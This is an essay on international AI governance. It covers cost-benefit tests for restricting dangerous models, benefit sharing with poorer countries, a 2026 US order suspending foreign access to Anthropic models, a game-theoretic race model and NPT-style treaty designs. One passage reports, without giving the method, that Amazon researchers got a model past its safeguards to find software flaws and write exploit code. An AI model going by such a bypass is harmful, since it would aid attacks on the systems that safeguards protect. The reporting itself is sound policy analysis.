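(misuses ÷ legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on misuses caught ÷ effect on uses caught)

A result above 1 means the harm the restriction prevents exceeds the value it destroys. As an invented example, suppose that a flaw-finding model has one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, that a legitimate use is worth $500 on average, and that a filter completely blocks whatever it catches. One filter catches 26 per cent of misuses and 9 per cent of legitimate uses, the rates OpenAI reported for an early tool for detecting AI-written text. A better filter catches 50 per cent of misuses and 5 per cent of legitimate uses.

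| Average harm of a misuse | Result with the weaker filter | Result with the better filter |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| $1 million | 0.6 | 2 |
| $10 million | 5.8 | 20 |

Neither filter is worth having if a misuse does $100,000 of damage, but both are if it does $10 million. In the middle row, the decision depends on how well the filter distinguishes a gang from an electricity company. These results are uncertain because nobody knows how many misuses there will be or how much harm a rare catastrophe would cause.

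Kapoor and Narayanan are more concerned with how much power governments would take. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. They consider voluntary testing before a model's release mild and export controls on chips modest, but licences for releasing models would be much more extraordinary.

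Anderljung and Hazell would keep drug-discovery models behind a service that blocks very toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need them. They admit that some people could still train their own models, but think reducing the number who can cause harm is worthwhile. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's test, a law requiring this would be partly extraordinary, because it would restrict chemists before anyone had used such a model in an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan would first try measures such as screening orders and tracking dangerous materials. Anderljung and Hazell also think those measures probably matter more than restricting the models, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the measures are enough. In a 2023 test, 36 of 38 companies sent fragments of a pandemic virus, which suggests that the measures were not enough, at least at that time.

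Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest objection to relying on restrictions is that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could make them ineffective, leaving a society that had neglected its other defences badly exposed. But their alternative, strengthening those defences, requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, and they concede that the US government has a poor record of organising this. A less restrictive measure may not be a good reason to reject a restriction if nobody is carrying it out. For a pandemic, requiring evidence of harm before imposing restrictions would also mean waiting until the disaster had happened, which may be why they allow precaution when the justification is strong enough.

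An international treaty limiting dangerous models would avoid their third feature, bypassing normal lawmaking, if legislatures debated and ratified it. It would still have the first two, because it would respond to predicted harm and restrict people who had done nothing wrong. An emergency order that cut off foreign customers overnight would have all three.

Both tests allow a temporary restriction on the flaw-finding model. As long as thousands of substations run on vulnerable software, later measures are weak and an attack could do great harm, so Anderljung and Hazell's first two conditions hold. A service that vets its customers might meet the third. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short-term restriction might help. The reason for the restriction weakens as companies repair their substations. A treaty would have to name someone to judge when enough substations were safe, and the countries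 waiting for access might not trust a judge chosen by the countries that already had it.

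## What would equitable access give, and who is asking for it?

Countries without frontier AI don't all want the same thing from the countries that have it. A clinic in Kenya may need a cheap medical service, a university in São Paulo may want chips, and a European security agency may want to test a model that could break into European power grids. Some governments mainly want a vote on the rules. A treaty that promised "equitable access" could meet one of these demands and none of the others.

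*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups most of these demands under benefit sharing. The paper, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, finds three motives for it: economic growth, self-determination and geopolitics. People with different motives tend to want different things shared.

### Three motives for sharing

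Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Someone who wants AI to help these people will care how much it raises their incomes and improves their schools and clinics, and may not mind who owns it. Markets could spread some of these gains without a treaty, because software is easy to distribute and the price of using a given model has been falling. But Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that rich countries may benefit sooner or more, and that AI could replace the cheap labour that many poorer countries rely on to compete. If AI took over the work of Manila's call centres, the Philippines could lose income even if every Filipino had access to the software.

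Self-determination means a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own people's values and interests, without undue outside control. A government with this aim may prefer a weaker model that its own engineers can modify over a better one it can only rent. It will also look closely at the conditions of any offer, such as a ban on building competing models or a requirement to buy the supplier's cloud services.

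Leading states also have geopolitical reasons to share. They may win allies and customers, persuade other countries to adopt safety standards, or discourage them from racing to build frontier AI. Some sharing protects the supplier directly. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a collision could endanger everyone's satellites. Helping Brazil repair its software could similarly stop an attack from spreading to American networks.

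These motives can conflict. A cheap foreign AI service might greatly help Brazil's growth while making the country more dependent, and a supplier that wants influence may welcome that dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction and call it benefit sharing.

### Seven things that governments could share

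| Form of access | What it gives | Main risks | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Money for any purpose | Corruption; dependence on aid | Future payments only |
| AI services | Use of a model without chips or weights | Misuse by customers; dependence | Yes, within hours |
| Weights | A model to run, study and modify | Removal of safeguards; further copying | No |
| Compute | The means to train or run other models | Dangerous training; stronger rivals | Rented compute, yes; chips already delivered, usually not |
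| Skills | People who can build, adapt and judge AI | Use in weapons work; emigration | No |
| The means to test models | Warning of what a model could do to a country's own systems | Leaks; use of the flaws for attack | Yes, and a new version may need a new agreement |
| A say in the rules | Influence over limits and exceptions | Slow decisions; vetoes | Hard under a treaty, easy in an informal group |

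Sharing income is the most flexible option, because a country where few homes have electricity may get more from a power line than from a better chatbot. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to share part of their profits with the world if those profits ever became enormous. Companies may find this promise easy to make now, but they will have strong reasons to escape it later. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to a non-profit, but abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments could instead tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, but only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023.

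Services reach people fastest, though prices set for Americans can exclude most people in a poor country. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Regional prices would help, but customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the discount. Organisations that pay for each use may find access much easier to afford, as in the Kenyan trial, where the model cost four cents per patient.

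Open weights offer more independence, because nobody can switch them off. They also let local engineers adapt a model to languages and equipment that its developer ignored. India's government plans to build applications on open models partly for this reason. But the engineers still need computing power. States could pool it, as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise rented chips for developers in poor countries. A company or state that rents out chips can check how people use them and cut off access. If chips needed regular authorisation codes, as some have proposed to prevent smuggling, a supplier could also disable chips it had already sold.

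Skills make the other forms of access more useful and last longer than any model. But people may not stay where they are trained. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India still worked there, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. Dennis and colleagues point to the IAEA's technical cooperation programme as a precedent for building expertise. Brown and Kaplow found that countries that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons, so teaching skills can carry risks too.

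A government that can test a model learns which of its own banks or power stations the model could break into. Testing requires only temporary access, but it produces a list of weaknesses that an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit rather than fix. Giving countries a say in the rules avoids this danger and doesn't require chips. Yet a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part in all of them.

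### Who uses AI now

Much of the gap in AI use between countries has little to do with export controls or closed models, since anyone in most poor and middle-income countries could open the same generative AI websites. World Bank economists estimated that in March 2024 the poorest countries, with roughly 9 per cent of the world's people, accounted for less than 1 per cent of visits to these tools. Middle-income countries, including India and Brazil, accounted for more than half.

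Lack of internet access is an obvious barrier. Dennis and colleagues cite World Bank data showing that 37 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, compared with around 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas. Another study found that 47 per cent of people in the region's cities had internet access, but only 12 per cent in the countryside. A treaty that opened every frontier model to everyone would not help a village without a connection. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with digital infrastructure and specialised applications for health, farming and public services, which carry less risk of misuse than general-purpose models.

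Forecasts of what poorer countries could gain vary widely. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that the World Bank thinks AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they act quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to enlarge Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over ten years, and only under the right circumstances. Both forecasts depend on investments, most of which must come before the AI.

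For a middle-income country with good internet connections, access to models and chips matters more. São Paulo has engineers who could adapt a frontier model next week, so a restriction on weights or chips holds Brazil back in a way that it doesn't yet hold back a country where most people are offline. Negotiators who speak of "developing countries" as one group can miss this difference. Brazil might accept a treaty that guarantees compute, while the Central African Republic might get more from money for fibre-optic cables.

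### What governments have asked for

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States drafted the March resolution, which calls for safe and trustworthy AI and urges countries to help developing countries share in its benefits. China drafted the July one, which focuses on building skills and capacity. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can cite against US export controls. More than 120 countries sponsored the US resolution and more than 140 sponsored the Chinese one, and each country supported the other's. Countries could agree easily because neither resolution covers military AI or obliges anyone to provide chips, models or money.

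The assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its agenda includes gaps in countries' AI capacity and the development of open models. The dialogue gives countries outside the G7 a place to speak, but it can't make binding decisions. India put access to AI resources on the agenda of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began with a British meeting on AI safety in 2023. One of the summit's working groups dealt with "democratising" AI resources such as computing power and data.

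China has made sharing AI a theme of its diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Chinese developers have partly backed these promises by publishing strong open-weight models. But if Beijing adopts its draft licensing rule for exporting weights, foreign users will depend on Chinese officials as well as American ones.

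In the UN's September 2026 annual debate, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to these countries being given standards they had little part in writing. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize said AI could widen access to knowledge, but that poor governance could leave countries dependent on foreign technologies and rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted developing countries to have an equal voice. The Straits Times reports that President Donald Trump told the UN the risks of AI were vastly overblown.

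Wagner asks for a part in designing AI and its rules, which cheaper or even free subscriptions would not provide. Speeches like hers rarely settle who should supply what, or whether a government that receives AI must share it with its own people. A state could demand equality with Washington and then use the model to watch its critics. Any promise of access between governments would need to address this, perhaps by sending part of the help directly to hospitals, universities and companies.

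### How the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026

Even rich countries found in 2026 that they could not count on access to advanced AI. In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software, but withheld it from the public because criminals could use it for attacks. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, more than 40 organisations joined, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, which supports freely available software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of use.

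Most of the early members were American. The UK AI Security Institute was among the first outsiders allowed to test Mythos, but the European Union had been asking for access since April without success, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted to prevent misuse but said all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said the Commission would, if needed, secure access once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In the meantime, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model.

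In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides were still discussing the terms on 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. One, Fable 5, was open to anyone. It had strong safeguards and passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. The other, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing.

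Three days later, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

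The government feared that attackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, foreigners could still get the capability that had alarmed the government from models outside the order.

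On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in his letter, and it remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the government's request, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks.

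Foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not have the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The British institute reportedly did not get 5.1 either, though it had tested the original. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA also had access by then to two OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

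### The legal basis and the terms of restoration

The Commerce Department sent a letter to one company instead of publishing a rule. The law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq that the department relied on two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

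Neither power fit the order well. Mayer Brown says that the department had never treated access to a model as an export, and had concluded in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not one. Nor had it controlled a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners regardless of their country or occupation. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order so soon that the courts may never rule on the question.

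Before the restoration, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also rejects more harmless requests from programmers. In announcing the end of the controls, the company made four commitments:

- to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
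- to report serious ways around the safeguards quickly
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic doesn't call these commitments conditions for lifting the order, and some continue work it was already doing. But it was negotiating with officials who could keep its best products off the market. The commitments don't give foreign customers notice, a hearing or compensation if the government issues another such order. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

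### Who gained and who lost

A restricted release protects people unevenly, depending on whose software they use. The one in April gave some defenders a useful head start. Techzine reports that members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 critical flaws in a single month. People outside the programme gain whenever a member repairs its products, so a Brazilian with an iPhone gets Apple's repairs without using Mythos. But Brazil's electricity company may run its substations on specialised software from a small local firm that isn't a member, and perhaps nobody in the programme is looking for its flaws.

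The worldwide shutdown in June did limited harm to customers. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and they could return to an older Anthropic model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* still advised companies to look for every internal tool that might call the banned models, because some software adopts the newest model automatically. An order that covered all of Anthropic's models, or that came a year after hospitals and banks had built their systems around a model, would do far more damage.

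If the Amazon researchers had exposed the full abilities of Mythos, a three-week pause could have been a small sacrifice to guard against blackouts. But nationality was still a poor test of who was dangerous. Under the order's terms, an American extortionist could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell its customers apart by nationality.

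ENISA's experience is stronger evidence of dependence. The EU is one of the world's largest markets, has a law on AI and had lobbied for months, yet its agency got an older version of the model five months after the first announcement. *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, on the Hungarian site HWSW, cites CNBC in reporting that Anthropic had to ask the US government for permission. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concludes that the EU needs to be able to test models' hacking skills itself rather than rely on what developers tell it. The Commission's action plan of July 2026 also seeks regular arrangements for secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A country with Brazil's bargaining power could expect to wait longer than the EU did, and poorer countries could expect to wait even longer.

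### Will access become scarcer?

In *Cut Off*, a commentary written before the June order, Leicht predicted that only a privileged few would have unrestricted access to the best models. He reasoned that developers would hold back models that could help criminals or that rivals could copy through distillation, and that they would not have enough chips to serve everyone. He also expected the US government, once it had a role in deciding who gets a new model, to use that role as leverage in trade and foreign policy.

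The shortage of chips is the least familiar of these reasons. A software company can sell another copy of a word processor at almost no cost, so it wants every customer, but an AI company uses scarce computing power for every answer. Better methods make a given level of capability cheaper, but the newest models have kept getting more expensive to use. Suppose that last year's model now costs a tenth as much to run as it did then, and this year's costs twice as much as last year's did. A clinic that can keep using the old model saves 90 per cent, while a security firm that needs the best one pays double.

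Leicht expects a new model to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it a few months later, often inside a limited product such as a chatbot. The two releases of 2026 fit this pattern. Selected defenders had Mythos, while the public had Fable, which used the same underlying model but blocked many requests. The June order also confirmed his warning about the US government.

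The return of Fable 5 counts against a more drastic reading, in which foreigners lose frontier AI altogether. Companies want foreign revenue, and each has rivals that may step in, as OpenAI did in Brussels. Leicht's argument also matters less for people who only need a good model. Defenders may need the best model, but if the checks work, most criminals will use older models too. The danger for Brazil would then come mainly from states that have the newest models, and from the months after a capability spreads.

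Leicht dislikes the future he predicts. He would strengthen defences to reduce the need for restrictions, and build data centres quickly to ease the shortage of chips. He also suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If a company broke its promise, the host could cut the power and leave the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't use. This might restrain a company, but a US government order would override the contract, and Leicht has to rely on angry companies to lobby against such an order. The plan also requires spare electricity, which many of the countries most worried about exclusion don't have.

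### Is wide distribution itself safer?

Some supporters of wide access think it would make the world safer as well as fairer. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 open letter that if everyone has models of similar quality, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. He also doubted that secrecy would keep model weights from hostile states, which are good at stealing files. He expected that closed models would therefore be available to a few big companies and America's adversaries, but not to universities and small businesses.

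Another argument for wide access is that if only one country has the best AI, others may fear that it will dominate or attack them. Leicht worries that a sudden division between countries with and without frontier AI could revive old conflicts. Wide distribution would leave fewer countries defenceless, but it could also tempt more of them to compete for the lead. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that if shared technology brings a lagging state close enough to win, it may join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Giving countries money or renting them AI services is less likely to have this effect than sharing model weights or training methods.

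Attackers gain from wide distribution too, and open weights let them remove a model's safeguards. For cyberattacks, Zuckerberg's argument is plausible when the defender is a large bank that can search its own programs for flaws thousands of times and fix the ones it finds. It is much weaker for an electricity company with old substations. Brazil as a whole may have far more computing power than a gang, but this won't protect the substations unless somebody uses it to defend them.

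Biology is the hardest case for the argument. A government with a million chips might design a vaccine faster than a terrorist designs a virus, but it would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people while the virus spread. Someone could therefore favour open models in general but make an exception for those that seriously help people make pathogens. Developers would then have to test for this ability before publishing a model's weights and, if they removed it, be confident that users couldn't restore it.

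Access through a service can spread defensive tools without these irreversible risks, if the right defenders are admitted. Project Glasswing grew from over 40 organisations to about 200, including ENISA and NATO, according to Techzine. Anthropic could add electricity companies in Brazil and hospitals in Kenya without publishing any weights, and could remove a member that misused the model. It would need more staff to check applicants, more chips to serve new members and, judging by events in 2026, the consent of the US government.

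## Can restraint be exchanged for access?

Anthropic could give Brazil's electricity companies access to Project Glasswing tomorrow and withdraw it next month. Some researchers would instead have states accept limits on building or spreading dangerous AI in exchange for benefits that nobody can withdraw at will. Brazil, for example, might promise not to train models above a certain size, and not to publish the weights of any model that finds software flaws. In return, its electricity companies, hospitals and universities would have guaranteed access to models that others had trained.

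The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access in exchange for restraint, and NPT+ would too. Either side can break such a bargain, so it can last only if neither expects to gain by doing so. The supplier may stop supplying once the other country has let its own laboratories decline, and the recipient may use what it learns to build the forbidden system.

### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, study this problem with a mathematical model of two states developing AI. The leader has made more discoveries than the laggard, and the gap is the number of discoveries between them. The game has many periods, each with three steps:

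1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident or another failure that harms both states.
3. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge, if any, to give the other.

Both states earn income from what they know. They split the income from knowledge they share, and the leader keeps all the income from what it alone knows. Any new discovery at the frontier might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the two states' strategic position. If it is, the race ends, and in every period afterward the winner gains and the loser suffers a loss. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

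Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

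The leader does better by sharing only if a race would harm it more than it could gain by keeping its discoveries to itself. A race harms the leader if the laggard might overtake it or would cause serious accidents. The risk of being overtaken shrinks as the gap widens, so a leader that is far ahead may see no reason to share. But a laggard that is close behind would rather try to win. In some cases, a bargain is therefore possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

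They give an example with these numbers:

- A state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period.
- Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI.
- A piece of knowledge earns 0.9 a period for a state that alone has it, or 0.45 each if both do.
- Each state's research does an average of 0.25 of accident damage to both states.
- The winner gains 1 a period and the loser pays 4.
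- Each state values a payoff 5 per cent less for every period it has to wait.

An income of 1 in every period is then worth 20 today, so winning is worth 20 and losing is worth −80. Solving the model with these numbers gives the totals in the table, where 1 is the cost of researching for one period. The gaps at which each state changes its decision match those in the paper.

| Gap in discoveries | Leader's gain from the bargain, compared with racing | Laggard's gain | Outcome |
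|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | The bargain holds |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | The leader stops sharing |

A laggard with no hope of winning shows where these gains come from. If it raced, it would spend 1 on research and suffer another 0.25 in accident damage each period, for a 40 per cent chance of a discovery. Under the bargain it avoids both losses and has a 36 per cent chance of receiving a discovery, because the leader shares after every discovery except the last. It therefore does better by accepting. When the gap is one, the laggard's chance of winning the race outweighs these savings.

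The bargain also requires the leader to fear losing. If the loser is worse off by only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would refuse the bargain whatever the gap, even though the laggard would always accept it. And if ordinary AI knowledge is valuable enough, both states race regardless of the gap.

Stafford and Trager do not report any case in which sharing itself makes the race worse, but their example implies one. If a leader two discoveries ahead gives one away, the gap falls to one and the laggard does better by racing. A related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) suggests a similar danger. In that model, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, though the result is different for bitter enemies.

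### Why money or a subscription may not be enough

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop its research. This sometimes works where sharing knowledge doesn't, but it can also fail. A laggard that has stopped research and receives only money falls further behind each year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the bargain at the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems by keeping the laggard close enough to start again if the leader stops sharing.

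Stafford and Trager mention API access as another form of compensation but do not model it. Such access probably resembles money more than knowledge, because a customer learns little about how to build the model and the provider can end the service. If Brazil closed its AI laboratories in return for subscriptions, it could have nothing to bargain with in ten years.

The bargain can sometimes work even when one side can't see what the other is doing. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret but may still prefer not to, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very damaging. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the bargain requires it to share one at fixed intervals. This can work too, but a leader that has had several unlucky years may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish bad luck from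 cheating.

The model assumes there are only two states, which never fight or sabotage each other and easily agree on what counts as one discovery. It also assumes that knowledge causes no accidents once the leader shares it, but a gang could steal a flaw-finding AI model from a laggard that guarded it badly. The leader still builds transformative AI, so the bargain does nothing for people who fear that system itself.

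Stafford and Trager support their argument with the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons. States without the bomb, including several that US intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building one within a decade, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Negotiators then added the promises about peaceful technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Dane Swango doubts that this was a real exchange, because the United States did not commit itself to helping the states that joined and did help some that stayed out. The exchange became clearer after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that the prospect of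 nuclear technology persuaded some states to join.

### Five designs

Several proposals combine restraint with access, including O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" and Trager, Harack and Reuel's plan to certify jurisdictions, much as aviation authorities check whether a country supervises its airlines properly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a joint laboratory that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to such development, wrote the 2025 draft agreement against premature superintelligence. Klein and Patrick, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect several overlapping institutions instead of one.

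| Design | What states give up | What they receive | Who decides | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Unregulated frontier development | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | The participating states | Loss of chips and other inputs |
| Certification | Leaving AI developers unregulated | Trade in AI products and hardware | An international AI organisation | Loss of the certificate, after which other states may refuse to trade |
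| MAGIC | Advanced AI development outside the joint laboratory | A share of what the laboratory produces | Member states together | Members enforce a ban on all other projects |
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10^24 operations; unmonitored clusters larger than about 16 H100 chips | Continued use of existing AI; assurance that rivals have stopped too | A coalition led by the United States and China | Inspections, then sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
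| Carnegie's overlapping institutions | Different limits in different bodies | Different benefits in different bodies | Each body's members | Varies |

Certification would require the least of Brazil, which could keep its laboratories and chips as long as it regulated them. MAGIC would require much more, because Brazil would get a vote in the joint laboratory but give up the expertise it would need to start again if the laboratory stopped sharing. MIRI's draft offers little new access, but it applies restraint most evenly, binding the United States and China as tightly as everyone else.

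Overlapping institutions are probably the easiest to create, because governments can agree on scientific reports or technical standards before they agree on inspections. If one body fails, the others can continue. But states could join the bodies that provide benefits and avoid those that impose limits. Exchanging restraint for access therefore requires tying the benefits to the limits, for example by offering cheap computing power only to states that accept inspections.

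*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours linking restraint to access within one agency, which would monitor states and also promote access. The paper argues that the agency could start small. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but the IAEA now carries out intrusive inspections and has 178 members. The paper also notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty backs the IAEA, while bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization have no comparable regime.

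Inspectors still need someone to act on what they find. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the IAEA can report a violation to its board, and the board can refer it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish violators itself. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 guaranteed seats on the board, and elected countries hold the other 22. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, Brazil might win a seat and vote to report the United States or China, but either country could veto sanctions in the Security Council.

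### When a supplier changes its mind

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a different reactor. But India refused the inspections that the United States began requiring of its customers in 1978, and American deliveries stopped. France took over as supplier in 1982. Americans could say that India had used peaceful help to build a bomb, and Indians could say that the United States had changed the terms of a signed agreement.

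The same distrust would affect AI, where protecting one side tends to expose the other. If Brazil holds a model's weights, Washington cannot cut off its access, but also cannot take the weights back if Brazil breaks its promises. Washington could enforce the bargain if it were able to disable everything it supplies, but Brazil would then have to trust Washington not to abuse that power.

Hosting computing power locally would help Brazil in some disputes. If the model ran in a data centre near São Paulo, Brazilian courts would have authority over the building, and patient records could stay in the country. The supplier could still withhold updates, or the authorisation codes if the chips needed them. It would also worry that Brazil might seize the machines and extract the weights. Encryption could make extraction harder, though perhaps not impossible for a government with years to work on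 it.

**Multilateral control of supply** has a nuclear precedent. The IAEA owns about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy some if its normal supply fails for political reasons and inspectors have no outstanding concerns about the country. An AI version could place models and chips with a trustee, who would keep serving a country if the supplier cut it off without an approved reason. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a frontier model is out of date within a year. The trustee could keep a hospital running on an old model, but a company defending its substations would need updates from the supplier that had cut off its country.

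The trustee's machines would also have to be located in some country, and its government could seize them. American planners faced this problem in 1946, during efforts to prevent destructive uses of atomic energy while sharing its benefits. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews these efforts. In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the planners suggested distributing an international authority's nuclear plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive advantage. The superpowers never agreed to a plan, so nobody knows whether this would have worked.

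**Published conditions for suspension** are the cheapest guarantee. They would set out who may suspend access, on what evidence, with how much notice and with what right of appeal. In the earlier example, a hospital network saved $100 million a year by renting a model, but a 10 per cent yearly chance of a sudden cut-off costing $1 billion created an expected loss of the same amount. If six months' notice reduced the cost of a cut-off to $300 million, the expected loss would fall to $30 million a year and the network would keep $70 million of its savings. Suppliers would want an emergency exception, which could let them suspend access immediately for a few days but require an independent panel to approve anything longer.

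None of this would necessarily bind the US government. It could override a company's contract, as it did in June 2026. A treaty would carry more weight, but under American law Congress can pass a later statute that conflicts with it. Tarapur kept receiving fuel because another country was willing to sell it, so a second supplier may be a better guarantee than any promise. But a second supplier also weakens the restraint, because a country that cheats can buy from it.

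### What governments want from a bargain

President Trump has shown little interest in sharing. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said in September that the United States led China by at least a year and perhaps two, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader also declines to share when the gap is too large. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence", or SI.

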